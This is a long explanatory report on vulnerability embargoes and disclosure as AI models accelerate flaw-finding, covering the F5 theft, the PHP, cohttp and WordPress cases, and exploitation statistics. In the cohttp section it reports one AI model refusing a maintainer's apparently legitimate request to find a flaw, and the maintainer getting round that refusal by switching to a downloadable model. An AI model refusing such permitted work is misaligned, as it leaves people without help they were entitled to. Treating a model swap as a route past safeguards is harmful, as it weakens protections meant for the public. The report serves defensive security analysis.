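F5's engineers had to keep notes on unfixed flaws somewhere, and any maker that finds flaws faster than it fixes them will accumulate more of these notes. When the backlog is steady, its size follows a standard rule about queues:

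number of unfixed flaws = flaws found per month × average months to fix one

If the photo viewer's maker finds 20 flaws a month and takes three months to fix each, it has 60 unfixed flaws on file at any time. If an AI model raised the number found to 100 a month, the maker would have 300 on file even if its engineers still fixed each one in three months. If they could fix only 60 a month, the backlog would grow by 40 a month, from 60 to 540 in a year. The maker would know far more about its product, but a thief who copied the file would get nine times as many unfixed flaws.

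If attackers have a similar model, they can find many of those flaws without breaking in, so stealing them would gain little. The entries most worth stealing are flaws that only the maker's model or private source code could reveal. A maker therefore has the most to lose from a theft when its tools are much better than its attackers' tools.

Each recipient of the information adds a risk of a leak. If each of *k* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking a given secret, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 1% risk for each, the chance of a leak is about 10% for 10 recipients, 39% for 50 and 63% for 100. Real partners are not equally trustworthy, and one spy inside a partner company could leak many secrets. But the calculation shows why a programme can leak even when nearly every member is careful.

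A maker can give partners less notice, so that a leak gives an attacker, for example, one day before the fix instead of 14. Partners would then have less time to prepare their products, so the maker has to weigh one risk against the other. It can also tell the companies that protect the most customers first and leave out those that add little protection.

A training halt would not make these secrets easier to keep, but it would stop newer models from adding to the backlog of unrepaired flaws and give engineers time to reduce it. Existing models already find flaws faster than some makers can repair them, though, so the backlog could keep growing for a while after a halt began.

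### Laws that require early reporting

Some governments require product makers to report flaws before customers can install a fix. China has done so since September 2021 under its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, and the European Union has since 11 September 2026 under its Cyber Resilience Act. The two laws cover very different sets of flaws.

| | China | European Union |
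|---|---|---|
| What a maker must report | Flaws in its products, whether or not anyone is exploiting them | Flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and severe incidents affecting a product's security |
| Deadline | Two days after learning of the flaw | A warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours |
| Contents | Product name, model and version; the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and reach | At 72 hours, general information about the product, the flaw and the exploit, and any protective measures |
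| First recipient | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A national cybersecurity response team and the EU agency ENISA |

The Chinese rules require the ministry to pass reports to the national computer emergency centre and a centre under the police ministry. In a 2023 Atlantic Council study, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the emergency centre shares reports with partners that include a part of China's main civilian spy agency. The rules also restrict researchers, who generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not give undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker. These restrictions keep flaws away from criminals and foreign governments, but they don't stop the Chinese state from using them.

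As written, the two-day duty applies to a maker's own products. It does not clearly require a Chinese security company to report a Microsoft flaw it learned about as a partner. Microsoft's new limits are therefore broader than the law's wording alone would require, perhaps because Microsoft cannot see what a partner tells its government informally.

The EU law requires much less detail at first. The 24-hour warning does not have to explain the flaw, and the maker can mark the 72-hour notice as sensitive. The maker must fully describe an exploited flaw within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice.

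The team that receives a notice normally shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. It can delay sharing on security grounds, for example during a coordinated disclosure, but only for as long as strictly necessary. In especially sensitive cases, ENISA at first receives only general information. ENISA adds a flaw to the EU's public database only once a fix or other protective measure exists.

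These safeguards did not satisfy everyone. In October 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the law, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that many government agencies would gain access to a live list of unfixed flaws. Spies would value that list, and some of the agencies work with intelligence services. But each exploited flaw on it is already known to at least one attacker, so a leak would mainly help other attackers catch up.

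F5 knew of no attacks exploiting the flaws described in its stolen notes, so the EU law would not have required it to report those flaws individually, though the theft itself might have counted as a severe incident. The Chinese rules would have required a report on each flaw within two days, for any product they covered. A maker that uses AI to find hundreds of flaws would have to send the Chinese government hundreds of reports, while its EU reports would increase only if attackers exploited more of the flaws.

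### What the thief keeps after the maker fixes the list

A theft arguably gives a single attacker a temporary advantage, while the maker can fix every flaw on the stolen list. F5's response partly supports this. Within 67 days of discovering the breach, F5 released fixes for the high-severity flaws it knew about, and a week later it had seen no sign that the stolen files had been shared publicly. A stolen note about a flaw is useless against a device that has the fix, and the thief's copy of the code becomes more outdated with every release.

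But F5 could not respond until it knew about the theft. If the intruders arrived in late 2023, they could have read notes on unfixed flaws for well over a year without F5 knowing. Customers who installed the October update late, or whose devices were too old to receive it, remained exposed longer.

The source code also remains useful to the intruders after F5 fixes the flaws it already knew about. They can search it for unnoticed flaws until F5 replaces the code. Against them, F5 is now in roughly the position of an open-source project, but without the outside volunteers who might read its code and report problems. Many open-source projects manage even though attackers can read their code, so losing secrecy does not make software indefensible, but F5 has to find flaws at least as quickly as the intruders do.

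A halt to new AI models might help F5, because each more capable model would give the intruders a reason to search the stolen files again. F5 could use the same model, but customers would be protected only after they installed the fixes. Under a halt, F5 could work through the code with existing models without the intruders getting a stronger one every few months. This would work only if the halt also bound whoever supplies the intruders' models.

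F5 needed no new AI model for its main security improvements after the breach. Burger wrote that the company's protections had been "strong in some places and not in others". F5 improved how it tracks and updates its own equipment, strengthened its monitoring, and put attack-detection software on the BIG-IP devices at the edge of its own network.

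## The OCaml and PHP fixes of 2026: embargoes in open-source projects

F5 wrote its fixes in private and delivered them directly to its customers. Open-source projects have a harder job because they have to keep flaws secret in code that everyone can read, and they usually depend on other organisations to get fixes to users. In August 2026, a maintainer of a web library for the OCaml programming language saw what looked like attackers' probes about ten minutes after a fix became public. In October, the developers of PHP, the language behind most of the world's websites, released fixes for two serious flaws. They had kept the flaws secret for ten weeks but lost control of the secret in the last day.

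### How an open-source embargo works

Suppose the photo viewer's faulty caption routine came from an open-source picture library that hundreds of other programs also use, and a researcher notices the missing check. Under an embargo, the repair goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the library's maintainers, the people who look after its code.
2. The maintainers confirm the flaw and write a fix in a private copy of the code, often with the researcher's help.
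3. They choose a release date and send the fix to distributors, the companies and volunteer projects that package open-source software for users. Each distributor adapts the fix to the versions it supports and tests it.
4. At the agreed hour, the maintainers publish the fix and a description of the flaw, and the distributors publish their packages.

Everyone has to publish the fix at the same time because it reveals the flaw. A distributor that publishes a day early protects its own users but leaves other distributors' users exposed for that day.

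PHP can't update itself the way Firefox can. Volker Dusch explains why in an interview with Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. Dusch is a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers. He says the PHP project publishes only source code. Most people get PHP from distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, or from ready-made images on Docker Hub, and other companies build products on those images.

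The secret can get out at any stage. A spy may steal the report, as happened at F5, or a partner may leak the early notice, as may have happened with SharePoint. Attackers can learn which program to examine even from an announcement that a critical update is coming.

Open-source projects can also leak a flaw in a way that F5 could not, because many of them review every change in public and test it on public servers. A volunteer who posts a fix for review therefore reveals the flaw, perhaps days before anyone can install a repaired version.

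### Ten minutes after the OCaml fix

Cohttp, an OCaml library for running web servers, had a flaw that could let an outsider read files the server was meant to keep private. Sapphire Livingstone discovered the flaw, reported it and helped fix it, according to the release notice, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who worked on the release, wrote that public discussion of a fix normally takes a few days and that a release within a week or two is reasonable. Within about ten minutes of this fix becoming public for discussion, his website was receiving requests that tested for the same type of flaw. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes his account in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*.

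Madhavapeddy inferred from the requests and their timing that automated watchers are monitoring public code repositories. He may well be right, but he did not see who sent the requests or whether the senders used AI. Scanners constantly probe every web server they can reach for common types of flaw, including this one, so similar requests might have arrived that day anyway. Checking the server's logs from earlier weeks for similar requests would help. A better test would be to publish, at random times, harmless changes that look like security fixes and see whether matching requests follow.

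Madhavapeddy also tested how much of a hint an AI agent needs, and Willison reports that his agents could find the flaw from only a slight one. Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company that generally publishes its models for anyone to download. Casco's newsletter *What We're Watching* adds that an agent found related weaknesses and built an exploit in under a minute.

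This is stronger evidence than the requests, because Madhavapeddy knew what his agents had been given and what they did with it. But he knew the answer, so he could tell at once when they were right. Someone watching public changes would have to pick the security fixes out of thousands and discard many false leads. At about a minute per attempt, that might be feasible.

The fix was already public when the requests arrived, so no embargo failed here. The case shows how quickly attackers may react to a visible fix, but it is much weaker evidence about how long a secret lasts when the fix stays private. It also suggests that attackers may now be able to find a flaw from a rumour that names only the program and the general type of mistake, at least in a library much smaller than PHP.

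The obvious remedy is to discuss fixes in private. Willison (2026) did this in September, after an audit with three AI models helped him and Alex Garcia find flaws in Datasette, his tool for publishing data. They worked in a private repository for almost a week. For most of the flaws, one wrote a test that exposed the problem and the other wrote the fix, so both examined each flaw. This works well for a team of two, but a large project would lose outside reviewers who might notice an incomplete fix.

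Private discussion does not shorten delays after the release, which were much longer than ten minutes. The cohttp advisory came out on 20 August, according to CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026). The flaw's CVE entry followed on 29 August, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026). At about that time, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed the library as vulnerable in every Debian release.

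Other maintainers have similar problems. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said his project received about 20 private security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters contained something that needed attention. CVE numbers used to take two or three days to arrive, but now they take three or four weeks, and he publishes fixes without them.

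Some researchers no longer wait for every affected program to have a fix before they publish a flaw. In June, the security company Calif published advice on a flaw that could exhaust a web server's memory. Two of the affected programs, Envoy and H2O, had not yet released fixes. In a message archived by Openwall (2026), Calif said it published because of "how short the commit-to-exploit path now is" (a commit is a recorded change to a program's code). Users could protect themselves sooner, but attackers learned about the flaw at the same time.

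### Who found the PHP flaws

Krazit (2026) notes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that, by some estimates, PHP runs on more than 70% of websites. The two flaws could let an outsider run code on many of those sites' servers without logging in. The PHP project rated each 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the flaws on 19 August and reported them on 24 August. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) credits a researcher at Calif with an earlier report, on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day and sent in further ways to exploit it on 18 September.

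PHP's developers already knew about part of the problem. Calif's *php2shell* traces it to a public bug report from 2020, which seemed harmless at the time. In 2024, a PHP developer found it again while fixing a different flaw from an outside audit. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit it but had no proof. The team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

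So PHP's developers had two years' warning, but white-box access did not help them much because they could not tell how dangerous the mistake was. The August reports showed how dangerous it was. Calif's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used the same model along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own.

Calif said it used only generally available models to find the PHP flaw, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* (2026). Others had already audited PHP with AI. Earlier in 2026, the PHP Foundation had scanned the code with Claude Mythos, but that scan had not led to a fix for this problem. Calif did not expect to find anything critical, because it believed every major AI lab had already searched PHP. It succeeded within days by asking questions based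 on a related flaw that one of its researchers, Stefan Esser, had discovered in 2004.

Three teams found the same mistake in less than three weeks. They were not fully independent, because OpenAI funded Calif's audit and Calif and Wiz used the same model. Still, a hostile group with that model could also have found the mistake, and would have kept it secret.

### Who knew before the release

The PHP Foundation says the fix became its security staff's top priority on 11 August. According to Wiz's timeline, which Willison reproduces, PHP did not acknowledge Wiz's reports or start a coordinated fix until 21 September. Both accounts may be accurate, because the developers could have been working on Calif's report for weeks before they answered Wiz.

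The repair was difficult because the mistake was in code that handles memory and errors for nearly every request. The same pattern could appear in many places, and Dusch said missing even one would be a problem. The team also helped prepare fixes for old versions of PHP that it no longer supports.

Distributors received the fix early. Cloudflare and other companies that filter web traffic got enough information to write rules to block attacks, which protected some sites whose owners were slow to update. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team did not know. The two companies and others also did research and technical work, but PHP's maintainers led the fix and release, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

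Each of these groups had a good reason to know, but telling each additional group made a leak more likely. The owner of a small website, who had as much to lose as anyone, heard nothing until the last day.

### The last two days

PHP planned to release the fixes on 22 October at 14:00 UTC. At about 15:00 on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to circulate on forums and social media, with a wrong release time and a severity score of 10. No technical details got out with them. The forum user responsible later said they had not known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

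PHP brought its public announcement forward to 19:30 that evening and moved the release to 14:00 the next day. Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that PHP reserved the right to release even earlier if details became public or attacks began.

About half an hour after the announcement, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the PHP Foundation thinks they helped others write exploits sooner. The video revealed only a few details, so this fits Madhavapeddy's finding that a hint can be enough.

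Then Chainguard, a company that sells secured software images, published repaired versions of PHP more than six hours before the agreed time. Gooding (2026) reported the PHP Foundation's complaint in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered that reports of exploits justified publishing early. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) argues that those reports do not withstand scrutiny and that Chainguard made the wrong decision. Dusch pointed out that people can now turn a fix into an exploit much faster, even when they have only the compiled program.

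Waiting would have put Chainguard's customers at risk if attacks had begun, but PHP had said publicly that it would release early in that case, and it could have done so for everyone at once. Chainguard's decision protected its own customers but put other distributors' customers at risk. Every distributor is tempted to do the same, because the first to publish looks quick while its rivals' customers bear most of the risk. The main deterrent is that a project can exclude them from its next embargo.

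Some owners protected themselves before any fix existed. The EU's cybersecurity service (CERT-EU) and Britain's NCSC advised organisations to take systems offline, and many websites became unavailable.

### Whether attacks came first

Several security companies saw attempts to exploit the PHP flaws before PHP released the fixes, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). SecurityWeek's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) also dates the first attempts to 17 October.

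The CVE numbers leaked three days after the first of these attempts, so the leak cannot explain that attempt. Someone may have passed on details privately, or an attacker may have found the flaw independently. Some of the activity may also have been harmless or ineffective. Dusch checked several exploits shown off on social media and found that they worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP.

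The attempt on 17 October may not have succeeded, and mass attacks started only after the release. If it was the first attempt, the secret had lasted 67 days from Calif's report, even as more and more organisations learned of it. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed because few people knew what to look for. Even so, PHP's experience suggests that a private embargo can still last for weeks when the developers keep the fix hidden.

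On 23 October, after the release, PHP published another flaw and advised users to switch off a setting until a fix was ready. Dusch considered this flaw minor in comparison because attackers could use it only under very particular conditions. The fix came almost four weeks later, in November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The November update repaired seven critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

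### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI used the PHP episode to propose a standard process for critical flaws in software that many other products depend on. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also have frontier models look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws elsewhere.
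2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early notice. A distributor might adapt the fix to an old version, and a security company might write rules to block attacks.
3. The team brings in governments. For PHP, this included the White House, CISA and agencies abroad.
4. Once the fix and the release plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the team publishes guidance and helps operators to install the fix.

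The maintainers decide who learns about a flaw early based on how many people an organisation can protect, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each recipient gets only what its job requires, which might be a few warning signs to look for in its logs or a working exploit. The maintainers reconsider the disclosure date if the flaw leaks, if attackers start using it, if a public change reveals it, or if slow repairs are putting users at risk.

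Most of this plan is sensible, and its fourth stage would shorten the time during which a large group knows the secret. But the plan might not have prevented the mistakes of October, because a project can only ask companies with early access to wait before publishing. Calif was one of the original finders and would be in the first stage of any such plan. Chainguard received the fix so that it could prepare, then decided for itself when to publish.

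The plan also assumes a project with enough people to run it. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. The PHP Foundation says that between July and mid-October the team published 15 CVEs and dismissed over 100 other reports because they were wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The OCaml Security Team had seven members in the first half of 2026. The maintainers of a library like cohttp probably couldn't complete even the first two stages.

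OpenAI leaves several questions open, including how long an embargo should last and how to repair old versions that no longer receive updates. It also asks whether governments and operators who have lost administrative access to their own systems should be allowed to use a flaw to get back in and repair them. Eventually it would like constant scanning of the whole internet to warn the owners of vulnerable systems or repair the systems directly. This would help people who never install updates more than a better embargo would, but they would have to let a stranger repair their systems.

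### Shorter deadlines and Red Hat's objection

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Its *90+30 policy* gives the software's maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. Otherwise, it publishes on day 90, although a maker that is nearly finished can ask for up to 14 more days. When attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days.

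*Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero will shorten its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The case for shorter deadlines is that secrecy protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. When several teams can find the same flaw within weeks, as they did with PHP, the last month of a 90-day embargo may protect hardly anyone while leaving every user without a fix. AI tools can also help software makers write and test fixes, so some need less time than before. A deadline also forces a decision, which PHP's developers badly needed in 2024.

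Project Zero did not report the PHP flaws, but its deadlines can be applied to the dates as a rough test.

| Deadline | Counted from Calif's report (11 August) | Counted from Wiz's report (24 August) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 9 November | 22 November |
| 60 days | 10 October | 23 October |
| 30 days | 10 September | 23 September |

PHP released its fixes on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report and 58 days after Wiz's. Counted from Calif's report, a 60-day deadline would have passed 11 days before the release, though a 14-day extension would have covered the gap. A 30-day deadline would have made the flaws public almost six weeks before the fixes, with most of the web exposed. The developers might have worked faster under such a deadline, but they already had people working through weekends, and one of their fixes still turned out to be incomplete.

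Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux and packages PHP for its customers, defends the older approach. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed at which AI finds flaws and creates exploits "cannot trump" the need for a process driven by people and trust. The PHP case partly supports her argument, because developers had to choose between imperfect fixes, and distributors had to adapt the chosen fix to many versions and trust one another to wait. A faster model would not remove the need for that trust. Red Hat also benefits from embargoes, since it is one of the companies told about flaws early.

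Fox and Project Zero are partly compatible, because a process based on trust can still have a short deadline. They conflict when a careful fix takes longer than the flaw is likely to stay secret. Thirty days should be plenty for a simple mistake like the photo viewer's missing check, but might not be enough for a flaw deep inside PHP. A single deadline for both will be too long for the first or too short for the second.

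### Embargoes during a training halt

Embargoes would probably keep getting shorter after a halt in December 2026. Calif found the PHP flaw with a model that was on general sale in August, and Madhavapeddy's agents used one from a company that generally lets anyone download its models. Anyone could build an automated watcher that collects public code changes and uses an existing model to read them. More attackers would learn to do this during a halt. OpenAI says it has found several other significant flaws that still need fixes, and it expects such findings to increase sharply in the coming months.

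People would also get better at using the models they have. The experts at Calif found in days what earlier AI audits had not, because they knew which old flaw to ask about. An attacker with the same knowledge could do the same.

A halt might still prevent a worse situation. Calif wrote that no model can yet find "all bugs" from simple prompts. If a future model could, any attacker with access to it would find an embargoed flaw without a hint, an expert or a leak, and keeping the fix private would do very little. Maintainers could use that model too, and might find the flaw first. But PHP took 71 days from report to release, and finding a flaw first would help its users only if the developers could release the fix before attackers found the flaw too.

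An embargo also depends on defenders having better tools than attackers. Zorz notes that defenders may not have enough time to prepare if widely available models are close behind the ones that find the flaws. A halt on new models that applied only to the leading labs would gradually remove the defenders' advantage.

Much of the delay at PHP arose because developers disagreed about which fix to choose, too few of them understood the code, and distributors needed time to prepare many versions. AI models were unlikely to solve these problems. The security team has begun to decide by majority, and the Foundation hired more people in 2026. These changes should shorten PHP's embargoes, whether or not AI training stops. Smaller projects would need money to make the same changes, and Craig-Wood was still losing a huge amount of time to security reports even with AI tools to help him sort them.

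## WordPress in July 2026: getting a fix installed before attacks spread

PHP's developers could publish a fix in October 2026, but they had to rely on other people to install it. The developers of WordPress, a free program written in PHP that runs about a third of the world's websites, can send a new version straight to many of those sites. They did this in July 2026 to fix "wp2shell", a pair of flaws that together let an outsider take over a site without a password. Attackers were looking for unfixed sites within hours.

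### Ten hours and $25

Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, found the flaws, as he describes in *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). He adapted instructions OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem and gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with WordPress's public source code. The model found a way to read a site's database. Kues asked whether an attacker could go further, and about four hours later the model had found a way to take over the site. In total, it worked for just over ten hours and used about $25 of his subscription. Kues spent the next day working out what it had done and writing a report for WordPress.

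If brokers do pay $500,000 for an exploit like this, its $25 cost was one twenty-thousandth of the market price. But the $25 doesn't include Kues's time and experience, or the cost of searches that find nothing. He is confident that no researcher could have done the same work in ten hours without AI.

WordPress's source code is public, so its developers had no advantage there, and anyone with the same model could have run the same search. They were lucky that the takeover worked only on versions released since December 2025, which gave attackers only about seven months to find it.

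### The week of the fix

Searchlight Cyber warned its customers on about 15 July and gave them temporary protection. WordPress (2026) released version 7.0.2 on Friday 17 July. It also fixed two older series and turned on forced automatic updates for the affected versions.

That day Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, sent its paying customers a rule to block the attack. Users of its free version had to wait until 16 August. According to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), the first suspicious probe arrived at 23:29 UTC on 17 July, and the first clear attempt to exploit one of the flaws came 13 minutes later.

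Searchlight Cyber had held back the technical details so that site owners could update over the weekend. This gave them very little extra time, because other people could compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. *wp2shell in the wild* (2026), by the security company ELLIO, reports that the company's decoys, which are machines set up to attract attacks, received the first probe on the morning of 18 July and real attacks that evening. By midnight UTC there was a mass campaign. Other researchers had published working exploits by the time Kues published his account on 20 July.

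CISA added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 21 July and set a 24 July deadline for fixing them, according to Canadian Web Hosting's *wp2shell WordPress RCE* (2026). Three days is short by government standards, but the deadline fell five days after the mass attacks began.

### Eleven million attempts and an unknown number of break-ins

Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports that the company's firewall had blocked more than 11 million exploit attempts, counting only the small share of users who had the paid rule. Ten internet addresses sent over 4 million of them. ELLIO saw similarly concentrated traffic, with 11,500 sessions coming from 241 addresses.

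Many of the attempts could not have taken over a site. Ullrich (2026) wrote in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* that the requests reaching his organisation's decoys only tested whether a site had the flaw. Some senders were also harmless. Wiz, the company that later found the PHP flaws, removed one address from its list of suspects because it belonged to a legitimate security scanner.

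Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) confirms that several attackers also succeeded in breaking into WordPress sites that organisations ran on their own cloud servers, and left backdoors. Wiz did not say how many sites they had entered, and it had not yet seen them steal data or move on to other systems.

Wordfence also cleans up hacked sites, and it normally gets more requests for help after a flaw this serious. This time it saw no surge. That is encouraging, but Wordfence's paying customers were among the least likely victims because they had the firewall rule from the first day. The owner of a neglected site might not notice a break-in for months, and might not hire anyone to repair it.

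#### How many sites had the fix

Kues cites estimates of more than 500 million WordPress installations. This is an upper limit on the number at risk because it includes versions without the flaws. In August, Searchlight Cyber wrote in *wp2shell* (2026) that automatic updates had reached many sites but millions had remained vulnerable. It gave no source for that number.

Wiz has better data, though only for organisations with systems in the cloud. When the flaws became public, 60% of the organisations using WordPress had at least one vulnerable installation, and 25% had one reachable from the internet. Within 24 hours those figures fell to 50% and 10%. An organisation that had fixed 99 of its 100 sites would still count as vulnerable, so the share of individual sites still vulnerable was probably lower.

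The full takeover worked only on versions less than eight months old, which probably also helped. Somebody usually maintains sites running versions that recent, or they update themselves. Sites abandoned years ago had versions too old to be affected. A 15-year-old flaw in WordPress, like one of those in Firefox, would also have exposed the abandoned sites, and far fewer of them would have received the fix in a day.

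### Forced updates and firewall rules

A WordPress site regularly checks the project's servers for new versions. Owners can choose which updates to install automatically, and for a very serious flaw the project can push a fix more forcefully. The owner doesn't have to read a warning, understand it or find time to act. WordPress has had automatic updates since 2013, and sending one requires no AI model.

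A firewall rule protects sites that have not updated yet. A web application firewall checks each request before it reaches the site and rejects those that match a known attack. WordPress's security team coordinated rules with hosting companies, which can protect all their customers' sites at once without changing the sites.

An alert from NHS Digital (2026) warned that blocking the affected feature might interfere with legitimate use of a site. A blocking rule also leaves the flaw in place, so an attacker who gets around the rule can still exploit the flaw. Cal-CSIC's *CSIC Cyber Advisory Chained Vulnerabilities Impacting WordPress Core* (2026), from California's state cybersecurity centre, therefore recommended blocking as a stopgap for people who could not update immediately.

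Automatic updates require a lot of trust because they let the project change the code on other people's servers. A bad update could break millions of sites, and an attacker who took control of the update system could send malware to all of them. Intruders at F5 reached the system where the company develops its main product but, fortunately for customers, apparently did not alter anything there.

### Sites and devices that updates do not reach

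Some WordPress sites never received the forced update. Matchbox Design Group's *What wp2shell Taught Us About WordPress Security* explains that owners can switch updates off, hosting companies can delay them, and some updates fail without warning. Matchbox sells website maintenance, so it has a reason to stress this, but Wiz found that many organisations still had vulnerable sites a day later.

Forgotten servers are a particular problem for universities. UT Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* describes department, laboratory and conference sites that students set up years ago before graduating, often on machines not listed in any inventory. If an update fails on one of these machines, nobody will notice.

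WordPress's update system also doesn't update the PHP that a site runs on. In *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?*, Censys surveyed WordPress sites reachable from the internet and found that over 70% were running outdated versions of PHP. A site could therefore have received the July fix for WordPress automatically and still have been exposed to the PHP flaws in October.

Network equipment is often harder to update than a website. Sophos could send urgent fixes to most of its firewalls automatically, but many makers leave installation to the customer, and unsupported devices may get no fix at all. Organisations that must test updates first, such as a hospital checking that its patient records still open, have a good reason to refuse automatic installation. They can use a firewall rule while they test, if a rule can block attacks on the flaw.

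### How soon attackers use a flaw

The best recent figures on attacks come from companies that count different things. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures roughly doubled from January to August 2026, from 5,045 to 10,740. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the group counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

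Google's researchers counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025, 8 of them zero-days, and 18 a month in 2026, 11 of them zero-days (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). By subtraction, exploited flaws that already had a fix rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, which is about 60% of the total increase. Faster installation could prevent many of those attacks. But zero-days jumped to 22 in August, and if that continues, fast installation will help with a smaller share of the problem.

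In September, Google's researchers thought attackers might be using AI to compare software versions and turn fixes into exploits. Two months later, Google found an AI tool built to do this, according to Laurente-Ticong (2026), *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*. Attackers were also targeting another newly fixed WordPress flaw by the end of October, according to Arghire (2026), *Fresh WordPress Vulnerability in Attackers' Crosshairs*.

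Other companies measure the delay before an attack, and their figures seem to contradict each other. Mandiant's figure for 2025 is minus seven days, as quoted in xm4ch1ne's *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026). In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026), who works for the exploit-tracking company VulnCheck, gives a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

| Measure | Starts | Ends | Latest figure |
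|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's time to exploit | The maker publishes a fix | First known attack | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck's time to known exploitation | The CVE entry appears | First evidence of an attack | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Verizon's time to patch | An organisation detects the flaw on its systems | The organisation has fully fixed it | 43 days (2025) |

Mandiant's figure is an average that includes zero-days, and a few zero-days can pull the average below zero. Suppose attackers use one flaw 60 days before its fix and two others 10 and 20 days after theirs. The average is minus 10 days, although customers had time to install two of the three fixes. Mandiant responds to serious break-ins, so the attackers it sees are probably more skilled than those most organisations face.

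VulnCheck collects reports from many sources and counted 495 newly exploited flaws in six months. A third were in website software, mostly WordPress plugins, which are add-ons by other developers. Its median time to attack includes old flaws first attacked this year, which makes attackers look slower. The time is also measured from the CVE entry, which can make attackers look faster if the entry appears after the public advisory. The entry for the cohttp flaw appeared nine days after its advisory, so an attack on the day of the advisory would have counted as nine days early.

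Both figures cover only flaws known to have been attacked, which are a small minority. VulnCheck added about 1.4 exploited flaws to its list for every 100 new CVEs in the first half of 2026. So the 80-day median doesn't mean that a typical flaw will be attacked within 80 days.

In the first half of 2026, about 200 flaws came under attack in their first month, almost the same as in 2025 (194) and 2024 (196), even though makers and researchers published far more flaws. So the fall from 120 days to 80 also doesn't mean that more flaws are being attacked that early. But Rapid7 (2026) found that attacks on newly published serious flaws doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146. The two companies use different lists and severity thresholds, so attacks on the worst flaws may have accelerated while the total stayed level.

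Organisations are getting slower at installing fixes. Verizon found that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's exploited list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably leaves out flaws they never finished fixing, which would make the true delay longer. Some of the data came from the security company Qualys, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Organisations that pay to have their systems scanned for flaws are probably more careful than average, so typical organisations may be doing worse than these figures suggest.

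### Trailing-edge organisations

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, calls the slowest defenders "trailing-edge organizations". They depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install updates quickly. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

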